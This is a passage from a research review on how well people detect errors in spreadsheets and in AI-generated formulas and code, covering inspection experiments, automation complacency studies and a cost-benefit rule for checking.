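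The comparison was somewhat unfair to the software, because it left out the maps that such programs draw to show where the pattern of formulas changes. In a field audit of 50 business spreadsheets by Powell, Baker and Lawson, these maps led to 43 percent of the errors found, Spreadsheet Professional's tests to 35 percent, and human reading to 18 percent. But the auditors ran the software first, so human reading could add only errors that the software had missed. The percentages also exclude errors that neither found. Aurigemma and Panko suspect that there were many, since the auditors spent an average of just over three hours on each spreadsheet and did not talk to its author.

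### Why logic errors and omissions are hard to see

Most of the 97 natural errors were planning errors, meaning the author had the wrong idea before typing anything. The inspectors found 48 percent of the planning errors and 69 percent of the execution errors, or slips.

An execution error often leaves a visible sign, such as a formula that points to an empty cell or differs from its neighbors, but a planning error may leave none. If an author wrongly believes that tax applies to revenue instead of profit, she will write a formula that multiplies revenue by the tax rate and copy it into the next year. A reader who doesn't know the tax rules will see nothing wrong, and the author will have trouble finding the error because she will check the formula against the same mistaken belief.

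Omissions are even harder to catch when nothing in the spreadsheet points to the missing item. *Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85 to 99 percent for slips, 40 to 60 percent for errors in individual formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions. The figure for slips looks too high, because in Anderson's experiment only 55 percent of people noticed a typed "25" where the formula needed C25, and 32 percent noticed a wrong number in the data.

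In the same experiment, people found an omitted variable more often than any other error, which seems to contradict the figure for omissions. But that variable was missing from one formula, and a reader can notice such a gap by comparing the formula with the labels and numbers around it. When the author never thought of an entire cost, the reader has no such clue. Aurigemma and Panko note that Anderson's test contained few errors of this kind, and few that required knowledge of the business. His average of 37 percent might have been lower if the test had included more of them.

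People also leave out things they have just read. Panko and Ralph Sprague gave students a task in which crews of two would build a wall in three eight-hour days. To get the labor cost, students had to multiply the hourly wage by two workers, three days and eight hours. Omissions made up 53 percent of all errors, and almost all of them came from leaving out one of those factors. A formula with one factor missing still returns a believable labor cost. Panko blames the omissions on the wording of the task, which gave people too much to hold in mind at once.

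### Whether visible formulas and experience help

One experiment casts doubt on how much seeing formulas helps people find errors. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) asked 113 MBA students to find eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups worked either on paper or on a screen, with or without access to the formulas. Overall, the students found about half of the errors, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who could not. A fifth group, which had a printout with each formula in small type under its result, found no more errors than the others but seemed less likely to report correct cells as wrong.

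The formulas may have helped so little because readers can often recompute a total on a single page from the numbers above it. A manager with sixty thousand orders can't do that and depends much more on the formula. Still, the students had a strong reason to read the formulas, since their whole task was to find errors, and seeing the formulas made no measurable difference. We therefore can't assume that users will find more errors just because a product displays its formulas.

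The effect of experience is less clear. Panko cites a 1993 experiment by Dennis Galletta and others in which people with more spreadsheet experience finished their inspection sooner but found no more errors. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) describe the same experiment differently in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, saying that expertise in both accounting and spreadsheets contributed to success. They also cite a survey in which experienced users found a much higher percentage of errors than novices. After participants in that survey learned about common types of error, they noticed more bad practices but fewer wrong numbers.

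Experience probably helps people find some errors, but they still miss many. Anderson's participants, who used spreadsheets for about five hours a week, missed almost two thirds of the errors he had planted.

### Why authors trust their own spreadsheets

People who build spreadsheets tend to think their work is much more accurate than it is. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment in which students built a spreadsheet and then estimated the probability that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10 percent, but 86 percent had made at least one error. When the researchers later told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14 percent without errors, well over half raised their hands.

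The students could judge only from the errors they had noticed. People feel thorough when they remember the errors they found and fixed, but they have no experience of the ones they missed. Programmers often learn about an error when the program crashes. A spreadsheet can display a wrong number without any warning, and its author may use it for years without finding out. In an unpublished study that Panko mentions, developers said they did not see how their spreadsheets could contain errors after spending "so much time" testing them. They thought it would be crazy to spend 20 to 40 percent of their time on testing, although software companies commonly spend about that much or more.

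Many authors check a result by asking whether it looks reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after the saying that whiskey is the most popular of the things that do not cure a cold. The check is quick and worth doing, and it will catch a total that is a thousand times too large. But the wrong totals for the North region, such as 1,850 in place of 2,550, would all look reasonable. An author who finds nothing odd may become more confident without good reason.

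Some spreadsheet authors are more realistic. When Powell, Baker and Lawson discussed errors with the people who had built the spreadsheets, many were neither surprised nor upset. Some had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had seen it give the right answer, and others thought the result was close enough. They were choosing how much accuracy the job needed. The researchers point out that whether the spreadsheets were that accurate is a separate question.

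### From one formula to the bottom line

A result that depends on many formulas is wrong if any one of them has an error that matters. A cell error rate of 3.9 percent may therefore be too high, even though it means that more than 96 of every 100 formulas are right.

Let *e* be the chance that a single formula is wrong. The chance that it is right is 1 − *e*. If two formulas feed one result, and an error in one makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely, the chance that both are right is (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*). For *n* formulas it is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error, and so of a wrong bottom line, is therefore:

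1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 3.9 percent and there are 25 formulas, the chance that the result is wrong is 1 − (0.961)^25, or about 63 percent. An inspection that finds 60 percent of the errors lowers *e* to about 1.6 percent. The table gives the chance of a wrong result at both rates and at 0.9 percent, the rate that Powell, Baker and Lawson found, not counting fixed numbers inside formulas, in their audit of 50 business spreadsheets.

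| Share of formulas that are wrong | 25 formulas | 100 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (laboratory average) | 63% | 98% |
| 1.6% (after one inspection that finds 60%) | about 32% | 79% |
| 0.9% (field audit) | 20% | 60% |

If 5 percent of formulas are wrong, a spreadsheet with ten formulas has a 40 percent chance of containing an error. According to *Thinking is Bad*, many people who hear the 5 percent figure guess that the chance for a whole spreadsheet is only 15 or 20 percent.

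The calculation counts each original formula once, however many times someone copied it down a column, because the copies usually share its errors. It also assumes that all formulas are equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent. In practice, errors cluster in the work of particular people and in the harder parts of a spreadsheet, which leaves more spreadsheets with no errors for the same average error rate. In Panko's 2000 tally of development experiments, 51 percent of the spreadsheets contained errors and most had 25 to 50 cells, so the calculation is roughly right but may give figures that are somewhat too high.

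Another assumption is that every error changes the result. In a second field study by Powell, Baker and Lawson, 40 percent of the errors had no effect on any number. If the same were true of the laboratory errors, the chance of a wrong result from 25 formulas would drop from 63 percent to about 45 percent.

The figures for one inspection assume that people are as likely to find one error as another, that they fix every error they find, and that they add no new ones. Anderson's results show that the first assumption is false. The errors left after an inspection are mostly difficult to find, so a second inspection by a similar person would probably find fewer than 60 percent of them.

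### Do the laboratory figures apply at work?

Powell, Baker and Lawson, the main critics of these estimates, object in their review to applying laboratory error rates to real spreadsheets. In the laboratory, a student builds a small spreadsheet in one sitting, for a problem someone else wrote, and rarely uses it afterwards. Real spreadsheets are often large, may have several authors, and are used repeatedly, which can expose mistakes.

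Using a spreadsheet exposes fewer errors than one might hope, though. In Teo and Tan's experiment, only 13 of 70 students corrected any errors when they later changed assumptions in their own spreadsheets, and the group also made many new ones. Inspection experiments may also overstate how well people find errors. Participants only have to look for errors in a short spreadsheet, while someone at work usually wants to get on with using the answer.

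The critics also point out that researchers disagree about what counts as an error. A fixed number inside a formula is often bad practice, but few people would object to the 1 in "last year's sales × (1 + growth rate)". In the critics' audit of 50 spreadsheets, between 0.8 and 1.8 percent of formula cells were wrong, depending on the definition.

This problem also affects the 94 percent figure. Of the 85 spreadsheets behind it, 30 came from one firm that audited financial models. The firm said its auditors raised "issues" on the first version of every model, but not how many of these were real errors, and the developers then revised each model about six times. Without these 30, the share with errors is still about 91 percent. Other audits in the set were stricter. One firm counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5 percent, and another counted only "major" errors. However,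 consultants who audit spreadsheets for a living told Panko that about 5 percent had serious errors. The safest reading is that most large spreadsheets contain errors, but the share with errors that would change a decision is unknown and much smaller.

The best evidence on the consequences of spreadsheet errors comes from *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008). Twenty-five volunteers from five organizations each provided a spreadsheet they had built. Two researchers independently audited each spreadsheet, then went through every suspicious cell with the volunteer who built it, because an outsider often can't tell a mistake from an unusual but correct choice. Of the 381 issues they raised, 117 were errors. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors.

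The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the most important affected number changed. Correcting 47 of the errors did not change it at all, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Most of the others changed it by less than 10 percent, but four changed it by more than 100 percent. The largest dollar error was about $110 million. Quality varied a lot between organizations. All five spreadsheets from a small consulting company had no errors, while one spreadsheet from another organization had 44.

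These results weaken the idea that almost every spreadsheet is dangerously wrong. They also show a limit of the compounding formula. The researchers had expected each spreadsheet to produce a few key results, but many contained hundreds or thousands of results that fed into nothing else. A spreadsheet with 1,000 formulas may have no single number that depends on more than 20 of them.

But the audits probably missed some errors. The volunteers were supposed to choose spreadsheets that they understood well and had built within the past year, which would favor good ones. The researchers say that they could not check most of the input data, and that this kind of audit cannot detect a badly formulated problem, which may be the most serious type of error. Their "omission" category covers only formulas that refer to a blank cell, which Panko notes is very different from his own use of the word.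 An error with no effect today may also do harm later, since the two cells that happen to match may differ next month.

### Newer studies and what they add

Research from 2026 still relies on these figures. Thorne and Collins cite cell error rates of roughly 1 to 5 percent and older findings that inspection is unreliable and spreadsheet authors are overconfident. Their own collection of public failures can't update the rates, because it contains only errors that someone discovered and reported. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) repeats that about 95 percent of spreadsheets contain errors, and adds an experiment on errors that appear when people rearrange a spreadsheet whose formulas were correct.

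Suppose a formula adds rows 2 to 7 and the user inserts a new row just above row 2. The formula then adds rows 3 to 8 and leaves out the new row. The researchers first asked five graduate students what would happen, and all five got it wrong. They then asked 12 people, most of them in their twenties, to carry out tasks in Google Sheets such as adding a project to a gradebook or sorting a table. Participants had a reason to want correct formulas, because they would share the file with a fictional colleague, but the researchers did not tell them to look for errors.

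By the paper's count, the participants ran into 57 such errors. They fixed 20, tried and failed to fix 5, and left 32 alone. In the gradebook, the existing formula for each student's project average did not include the new project, and 10 of the 12 participants never corrected it. Anyone who clicked on the cell could have seen which columns the formula covered. The sample is small and the errors are of a special kind, but the 35 percent success rate suggests that people find fewer errors during ordinary work than in an experiment where they are told to search.

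Visible formulas are therefore a weaker safeguard than they appear. If an AI model's errors are about as hard to see as people's, a user who carefully reads every formula can expect to find only slightly more than half of them, and a smaller share of the planning errors and omissions that are likely when the model misreads a request.

Visible formulas are still useful, partly because people seem to be better at judging a suspicious formula than at finding one. Powell, Lawson and Baker report that most spreadsheet authors quickly saw that a formula was wrong once someone had pointed it out, and only very rarely needed an explanation of why. A visible formula lets a user settle a doubt she already has, but reading through a workbook is an unreliable way to find errors. Those spreadsheet authors also knew what each part of their own work was for, whereas a user who asks a model to build the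 workbook starts without that knowledge.

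## Why do people check less when a tool is usually right?

The inspection experiments measured how many errors people find when asked to look. But a manager whose AI assistant has given her correct totals for six months may have stopped looking. Psychologists saw this problem decades earlier in pilots and power-plant operators, whose jobs had become watching machines that nearly always ran correctly.

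Researchers distinguish automation complacency from automation bias. Complacency means not monitoring a usually reliable automated system closely enough. Bias means following the system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. The manager is complacent if she no longer opens the cells that Copilot fills in, which keeps her from noticing errors there. She shows automation bias if the North sales team sends her a different total and she keeps Copilot's without finding out why the two disagree.

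### A flight simulator with an imperfect assistant

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 people each used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 adults.

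The participants used a joystick to keep a target in the center of a window and, at the same time, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level. Meanwhile, an automatic system watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a gauge's pointer away from the middle of its scale. When the system caught a fault, a red light came on and the system corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

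For some participants, the system detected a constant share of faults, either 14 of every 16 (87.5 percent) or 9 of 16 (56.25 percent). For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Both groups were about equally good at catching missed faults at first, but they had clearly diverged after about 20 minutes. Participants with the varying system went on to catch more than 80 percent of the faults the system missed, while those with the constant system caught far fewer in session after session. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants had found over 70 percent of the faults when they watched the gauges without any automation, so the constant system had made them worse at a job they could do. When the researchers switched the automatic system off for the last 20 minutes, the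 constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

Surprisingly, whether the system missed two faults in each block or seven made no significant difference within the constant group. The experiment divided 24 people among four schedules, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites later studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. But it seems that a tool doesn't have to be very good to make people stop watching, as long as it behaves the same way from day to day. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and keep that view if the device seems unchanged.

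In the 1993 paper, participants who had only the gauges to watch detected the system's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they had other work to do.

### Where people direct their attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap because, in both, people give less attention to information that could show the system is wrong. They found that both affect experts as well as beginners, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Knowing spreadsheets may therefore help an accountant judge a formula without making her more likely to look at it.

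Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues describe research in which people who missed an automated system's errors had spent less time looking at the part of the screen where the errors appeared. In two other studies, people remained complacent even when researchers moved that part to the center of the screen. Excel displays the selected cell's formula above the grid, so a faulty formula can be in plain view while the manager thinks about the report she is writing.

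Information can also be visible in one place but missing where people need it. Gouraud and colleagues describe a fatal air crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, in which the pilots selected the wrong units for their descent and the aircraft came down much more steeply than they expected. The selection button showed the unit, but the display did not. A spreadsheet total has the same weakness when the user has to click to see which dates it covers.

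### Bainbridge on what automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation gives people a job they are badly suited to. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

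Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. An operator usually has to step in when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal running. But manual skill fades without practice, and knowledge is hard to recall unless it is used often. Bainbridge noted that operators at the time had run their plants by hand before automation, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training.

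This is a prediction for spreadsheets, because the evidence came from industrial plants and aircraft, but it is plausible. Many people who now check Copilot's formulas learned to write such formulas themselves. A new employee who has only ever asked for totals will have had less practice at noticing a "less than" sign that leaves out the last day of a quarter.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do. If a computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that it applies its rules correctly. People can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable, the same weak test spreadsheet authors use when they check whether a total looks reasonable.

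The paper's remedy is an early argument for intermediate artifacts. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with a result cannot find the step where the disagreement begins. On this view, a model that could calculate the North total with a compact Python script should write a SUMIFS formula instead if the manager can read only the formula. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a control system can compensate for a fault so well that nobody notices it until it is out of control. A silent error in a spreadsheet may never be noticed at all.

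### When checking costs more than it saves

Checking takes time, and a user who weighs that time against the risk will sometimes be right to skip it. The explanations above rest on the assumption that people should keep watching and fail to do so.

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if she uses a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. If the manager does not check, she can expect to lose *p* × *L* on average. If she checks, she pays *c* every time, and she still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and her check misses the error. Checking is the cheaper choice when:

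*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

This simplifies to:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *d* is 0.6, the average detection rate in the inspection experiments, a wrong total would cost the firm $1,000, and a check takes $5 worth of her time. Checking is worthwhile if *p* × 600 is more than 5, which means an error rate above about 0.8 percent. She should therefore check every total if the model gets one in 50 wrong, but none if it gets one in 200 wrong. At that lower rate, unchecked errors would cost an average of $5 per total, while checking would cost $5 plus an average of $2 for the errors she missed.

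The stakes matter as much as the error rate. For a figure in a loan application, where a mistake might cost $100,000, the same check is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 0.008 percent. But if most of the loss would fall on a colleague or a customer, the user may not care enough to make a check that is worthwhile overall.

Under this rule, a more accurate model can leave more errors in the finished report. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. At 1 percent, the manager checks and finds 60 percent of the errors, so 0.4 percent of totals still contain an error. At 0.8 percent, she no longer checks, so all of the errors get through. She is slightly better off, but her readers see twice as many wrong totals.

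### What happens to the threshold without a formula

Losing the formula usually makes a check more expensive, less effective or both. The figures below are invented for illustration, with a loss of $1,000 in every case:

| What the manager has | How she checks | Cost of check (*c*) | Chance of finding an error (*d*) | Checking pays if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula she can read | Reads it | $5 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
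| A script she reads with difficulty | Works through it | $15 | 0.4 | 3.8% |
| Only a number and a sentence | Asks whether they seem reasonable | $5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Only a number | Calculates it again from the orders | $60 | 0.9 | 6.7% |

Recalculating from the orders may find more errors than reading a formula does. A user with no formula or code to read can therefore still have a high chance of finding errors, but only with much more effort.

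If the model gets 2 percent of its totals wrong, checking is worthwhile only in the first row. A manager with a readable formula would check and leave errors in 0.8 percent of totals, while a manager with any of the other three records would skip the check and leave errors in 2 percent. Both managers are attentive and make a sensible choice given the record they have. The rule therefore predicts that users will check less when a product hides or omits the formula, even if they never become complacent.

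It also favors formulas by assuming, for simplicity, that a user treats every answer alike. A sensible user might skip the routine totals and check those with unusual dates or large refunds. That works only if she can tell which answers are risky, and people find it hard to predict which tasks a model will fail.

### Experiments on the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort against reward in this way. Overreliance here means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had found that people did this just as often when the AI explained its answer, and some researchers blamed built-in biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed that in those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task itself.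 In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the ingredients, but people still had to guess the calories in each one and add them up.

In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took much more effort than checking the explanation, people accepted wrong advice less often when they had an explanation. Explanations helped more when they were easier to follow. People also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

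These results fit the checking rule, in which a lower *c* or a higher *L* makes a check more worthwhile. They also suggest that an artifact will change what users do when reading it is much easier than redoing the work. Reading a SUMIFS formula takes a minute, while adding up sixty thousand orders by hand would take days, so the formula is like an easy explanation of a hard maze. But a manager who reads code slowly could add up six orders by hand sooner than she could understand a Python script that does it.

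A path through a maze is easier to check than a spreadsheet. Someone who follows the path can see whether it reaches the exit, but a spreadsheet total doesn't show whether it is correct, and people who read the formulas still miss many errors. The experiment shows that people check more when checking takes little effort, but not that they check well.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) had a less encouraging result, even with a fuller display of the AI's steps. In the study, 193 people each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was correct either 65 or 90 percent of the time. Some participants saw the scores the aid gave each vehicle. Others also saw how it calculated them, including which hazards it counted and how much it added or subtracted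 for each. When the aid was wrong, it had either left out a hazard that mattered or misjudged the size of an effect, and both kinds of error are familiar from spreadsheets.

The fuller display made people faster and more accurate overall, and those with the less reliable aid rejected less of its good advice. But it did not reduce how often people accepted wrong advice from the aid that was right 90 percent of the time. The researchers think people may have monitored this aid less, in which case the extra information went unused. We can't tell from this result whether participants decided checking wasn't worth the effort or simply stopped thinking about it. The outcome for a product designer is the same either way, since showing the steps helped least with the tool people already trusted.

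### Users have to guess the error rate

To use the checking rule, the manager needs a value for *p*, how often the model gets her kind of question wrong, and she has to learn it from experience. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, examined three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After every ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and then estimated the chance that it would be right about the next one. For most students, the aid's reliability changed partway through without notice, in some cases from 95 to 55 percent. Their estimates moved toward the new rate but did not fully catch up. The aid's latest result also had a large effect on the estimates.

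Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical models of this kind of learning. One of them, the delta rule, moves the estimate a fixed part of the way toward each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (latest result − old estimate)

To apply it to an error rate, count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose the manager thinks the model is wrong 2 percent of the time, and *a* is 0.1. If she then catches an error, her estimate rises to 11.8 percent, and she checks carefully. Each answer that seems correct lowers the estimate by a tenth of its value. After 26 of them it falls below 0.8 percent, and she stops checking again, although the model may be as unreliable as before.

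Unlike spreadsheet users, the students in the experiment were told about every error. A silent error looks like a correct answer, so it lowers the manager's estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 1.2 percent and her checks find 60 percent of the errors, she will see errors in only about 0.7 percent of the totals. That is below the threshold, so she will stop checking even though the true rate still justifies it. From then on she finds no errors herself, and her trust in the model can only grow until a mistake comes to light some other way.

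### Evidence from generative AI

*When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about what happens to users' judgment as models improve. The researchers expect plainly wrong facts and sums to become rarer, because models are getting better, can hand arithmetic to dependable software, and can work alongside tools that help users spot mistakes. But much spreadsheet work has no single right answer. A manager who asks for a shortlist of suppliers needs criteria, and the model will offer some that seem sensible. People tend to settle for a good-enough solution, so she may never ask what the criteria leave out. Sarkar and colleagues argue that users lose the habit of evaluating a problem and its solution as a whole as they hand over more of this work.

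This is a reason to worry about the errors that people already found hardest to see, such as a wrong idea about the business or a missing cost. As evidence, the paper cites studies in which people who used AI produced more similar work. It also presents a prototype that criticizes its own suggestions. It does not measure whether spreadsheet users think less carefully than before.

In the best-known attempt to measure this, a 2025 survey, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about times they had used generative AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The checking rule predicts the direction of both results, because confidence in the AI means a low estimate of *p*, and a skilled user is more likely to find an error. But the survey relied on what people remembered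 and chose to report, so they could not report a failure to check if they had accepted a wrong answer without noticing. It also could not show whether confidence caused people to check less, or whether they felt confident because they gave the AI easy tasks.

To study complacency, Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people about their attitudes to monitoring automation and how often they would check an automated system in several imagined situations. The two sets of answers correlated moderately, at −0.42. The researchers note that observing what people actually monitor, for example with eye tracking, would provide stronger evidence.

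For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with real money. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People do rely less on a tool when they see it fail, but here five times as many errors lowered the average bid by less than a quarter. Bids also reflected participants' confidence in themselves, because success depended partly on the prompts they wrote.

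The researchers had expected failures on the simplest diagrams to put people off more, but they found no significant difference. If spreadsheet users react the same way, a model that gets an easy total wrong will not make them much more suspicious than one that fails on a difficult forecast. But the experiment measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they would check its work. The researchers also told participants which diagrams the tool had failed on, whereas nothing alerts a user to a silent error.

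Incident reports can show that unchecked errors cause harm outside the laboratory. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used three AI models to sort 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Incidents in which people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking rose in number as more people used AI, and they remained a steady part of the total. Like Thorne and Collins's collection of spreadsheet failures, the database depends on reports, so it cannot show what share of answers people check. Ibrahim and colleagues also give a reason why people might check language models less than older machines. The models tend to write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and readers can mistake this style for accuracy.

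### From the cockpit to the desk

Errors should be easier for a manager to catch in a spreadsheet than for a pilot to catch in a flight simulator. In the simulator a fault lasted ten seconds, but a wrong formula stays in the workbook until someone changes it, so the manager can check it at a quiet time. She also doesn't have to watch a display continuously, so the half-hour limit on attention applies to her only during a long inspection.

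Complacency disappeared when participants had only one task, which probably strengthens the comparison with end users, because they usually have other work to do. An end user asks for a total because she needs it for a budget, an order or a meeting. Few people outside auditing sit down only to inspect a workbook, as the single-task participants did with their gauges. The Google Sheets users whom Coblenz and colleagues watched had other tasks to finish, and they left most of the errors uncorrected.

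It is harder to say when checking less is a mistake. Merritt and colleagues point out that researchers often infer complacency from a missed error, which is circular if complacency is also supposed to explain the miss. Some researchers therefore compare how often people monitor a system with how often they should. The checking rule provides such a standard for a spreadsheet. A manager who skips a $5 check on a $1,000 figure with a 0.5 percent error rate has made a reasonable choice, even if the figure turns out to be wrong. If the error rate is 5 percent and the formula is in the cell, she should have read the formula.

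Few people can apply that standard to their own work, because they know neither the model's error rate nor their own chance of finding a mistake. The experiments also offer little guidance for very reliable models, because the aids in the flight simulator, vehicle and diagram studies all failed at least one time in ten. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in their 1992 report that complacency could also cause trouble with systems that are right at least 99 percent of the time, but they did not test one. If people using such systems behave like those in the experiments, many will not open the formula at all, so their skill at reading it will not help them catch errors.

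## Do people who can read code find the errors AI puts in it?

Programmers and data analysts are better placed than most users to catch an AI model's errors because they often have the code in front of them and can read it. Yet in a 2026 experiment, people who knew Python fixed only 39 percent of the silent errors in an AI agent's code. Most of them kept checking, unlike the complacent operators in the flight simulator, but often in ways that could not have exposed the error.

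### An experiment with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming jobs, such as adding up members' charges. Six participants rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. For each job, the agent wrote one function, a piece of code that does one task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

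Each participant received six jobs. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible failure, which made an automatic check fail and which a comment pointed out. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the check. Participants needed a pass before they could hand over their work, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions and could miss errors.

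Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and recognized four more that they failed to fix. They readily identified the visible failures. The paper gives no percentage for these, but it would mean little because participants couldn't submit their work while the check was failing.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects that remained in the code. In the first round of three jobs, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The paper reports no confidence figures for the correct code or the visible failures, so we can't tell whether people felt less sure of wrong code than of right code.

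Skill made a difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the first and last groups were small. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The type of defect mattered even more:

| Job | Silent defect | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
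| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one class from some lists | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |

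Two of these defects resemble faults in the manager's sales formula. The code that ignored refunds is like the formula that returned 2,850, and most participants caught it. The code that merged back-to-back classes used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", a boundary mistake like the one that dropped the orders of 30 September. Only one person in 12 fixed it, although participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on that task, compared with 6.1 minutes on the charges task. A likely reason is that the charges task mentioned refunds, while people had to think of back-to-back classes themselves.

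### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 jobs with a silent defect:

| How far the participant got | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Looked into a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
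| Fixed the defect | 28 |

General checks included rerunning the example supplied with the task and asking the agent to "check" its work without telling it what to look for. These took effort but had little chance of exposing the defect. Even a sensible test could miss it. In the charges job, for example, a test with a cancelled charge would have given the right answer. To find the defect, a participant needed to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and notice that the balance, which should have been zero, was not.

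In 34 of the 43 failures, participants produced no evidence that could have revealed the defect. One participant ran the available tests and, when they passed, assumed the code was correct. Another noticed that the supplied example did not cover a requirement about capital letters, tested that requirement, and saw the code fail.

Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown them the results of the first three jobs. In the second round they were no more likely to go beyond the required check, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". The 28 percent figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, where few people learn afterwards which errors they missed. It is close to the 35 percent that Coblenz and colleagues'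 participants fixed in Google Sheets, and well below the 60 percent average in the spreadsheet inspection experiments.

The extra suspicion may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one job with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is tentative, but it fits the learning model in which every answer that seems correct lowers a user's estimate of the error rate.

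Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on jobs where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on jobs where they did not. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. They also spent 62 percent of their time not typing on the jobs where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting messages or clicks could therefore be a poor way for a company to judge how well its staff oversee AI.

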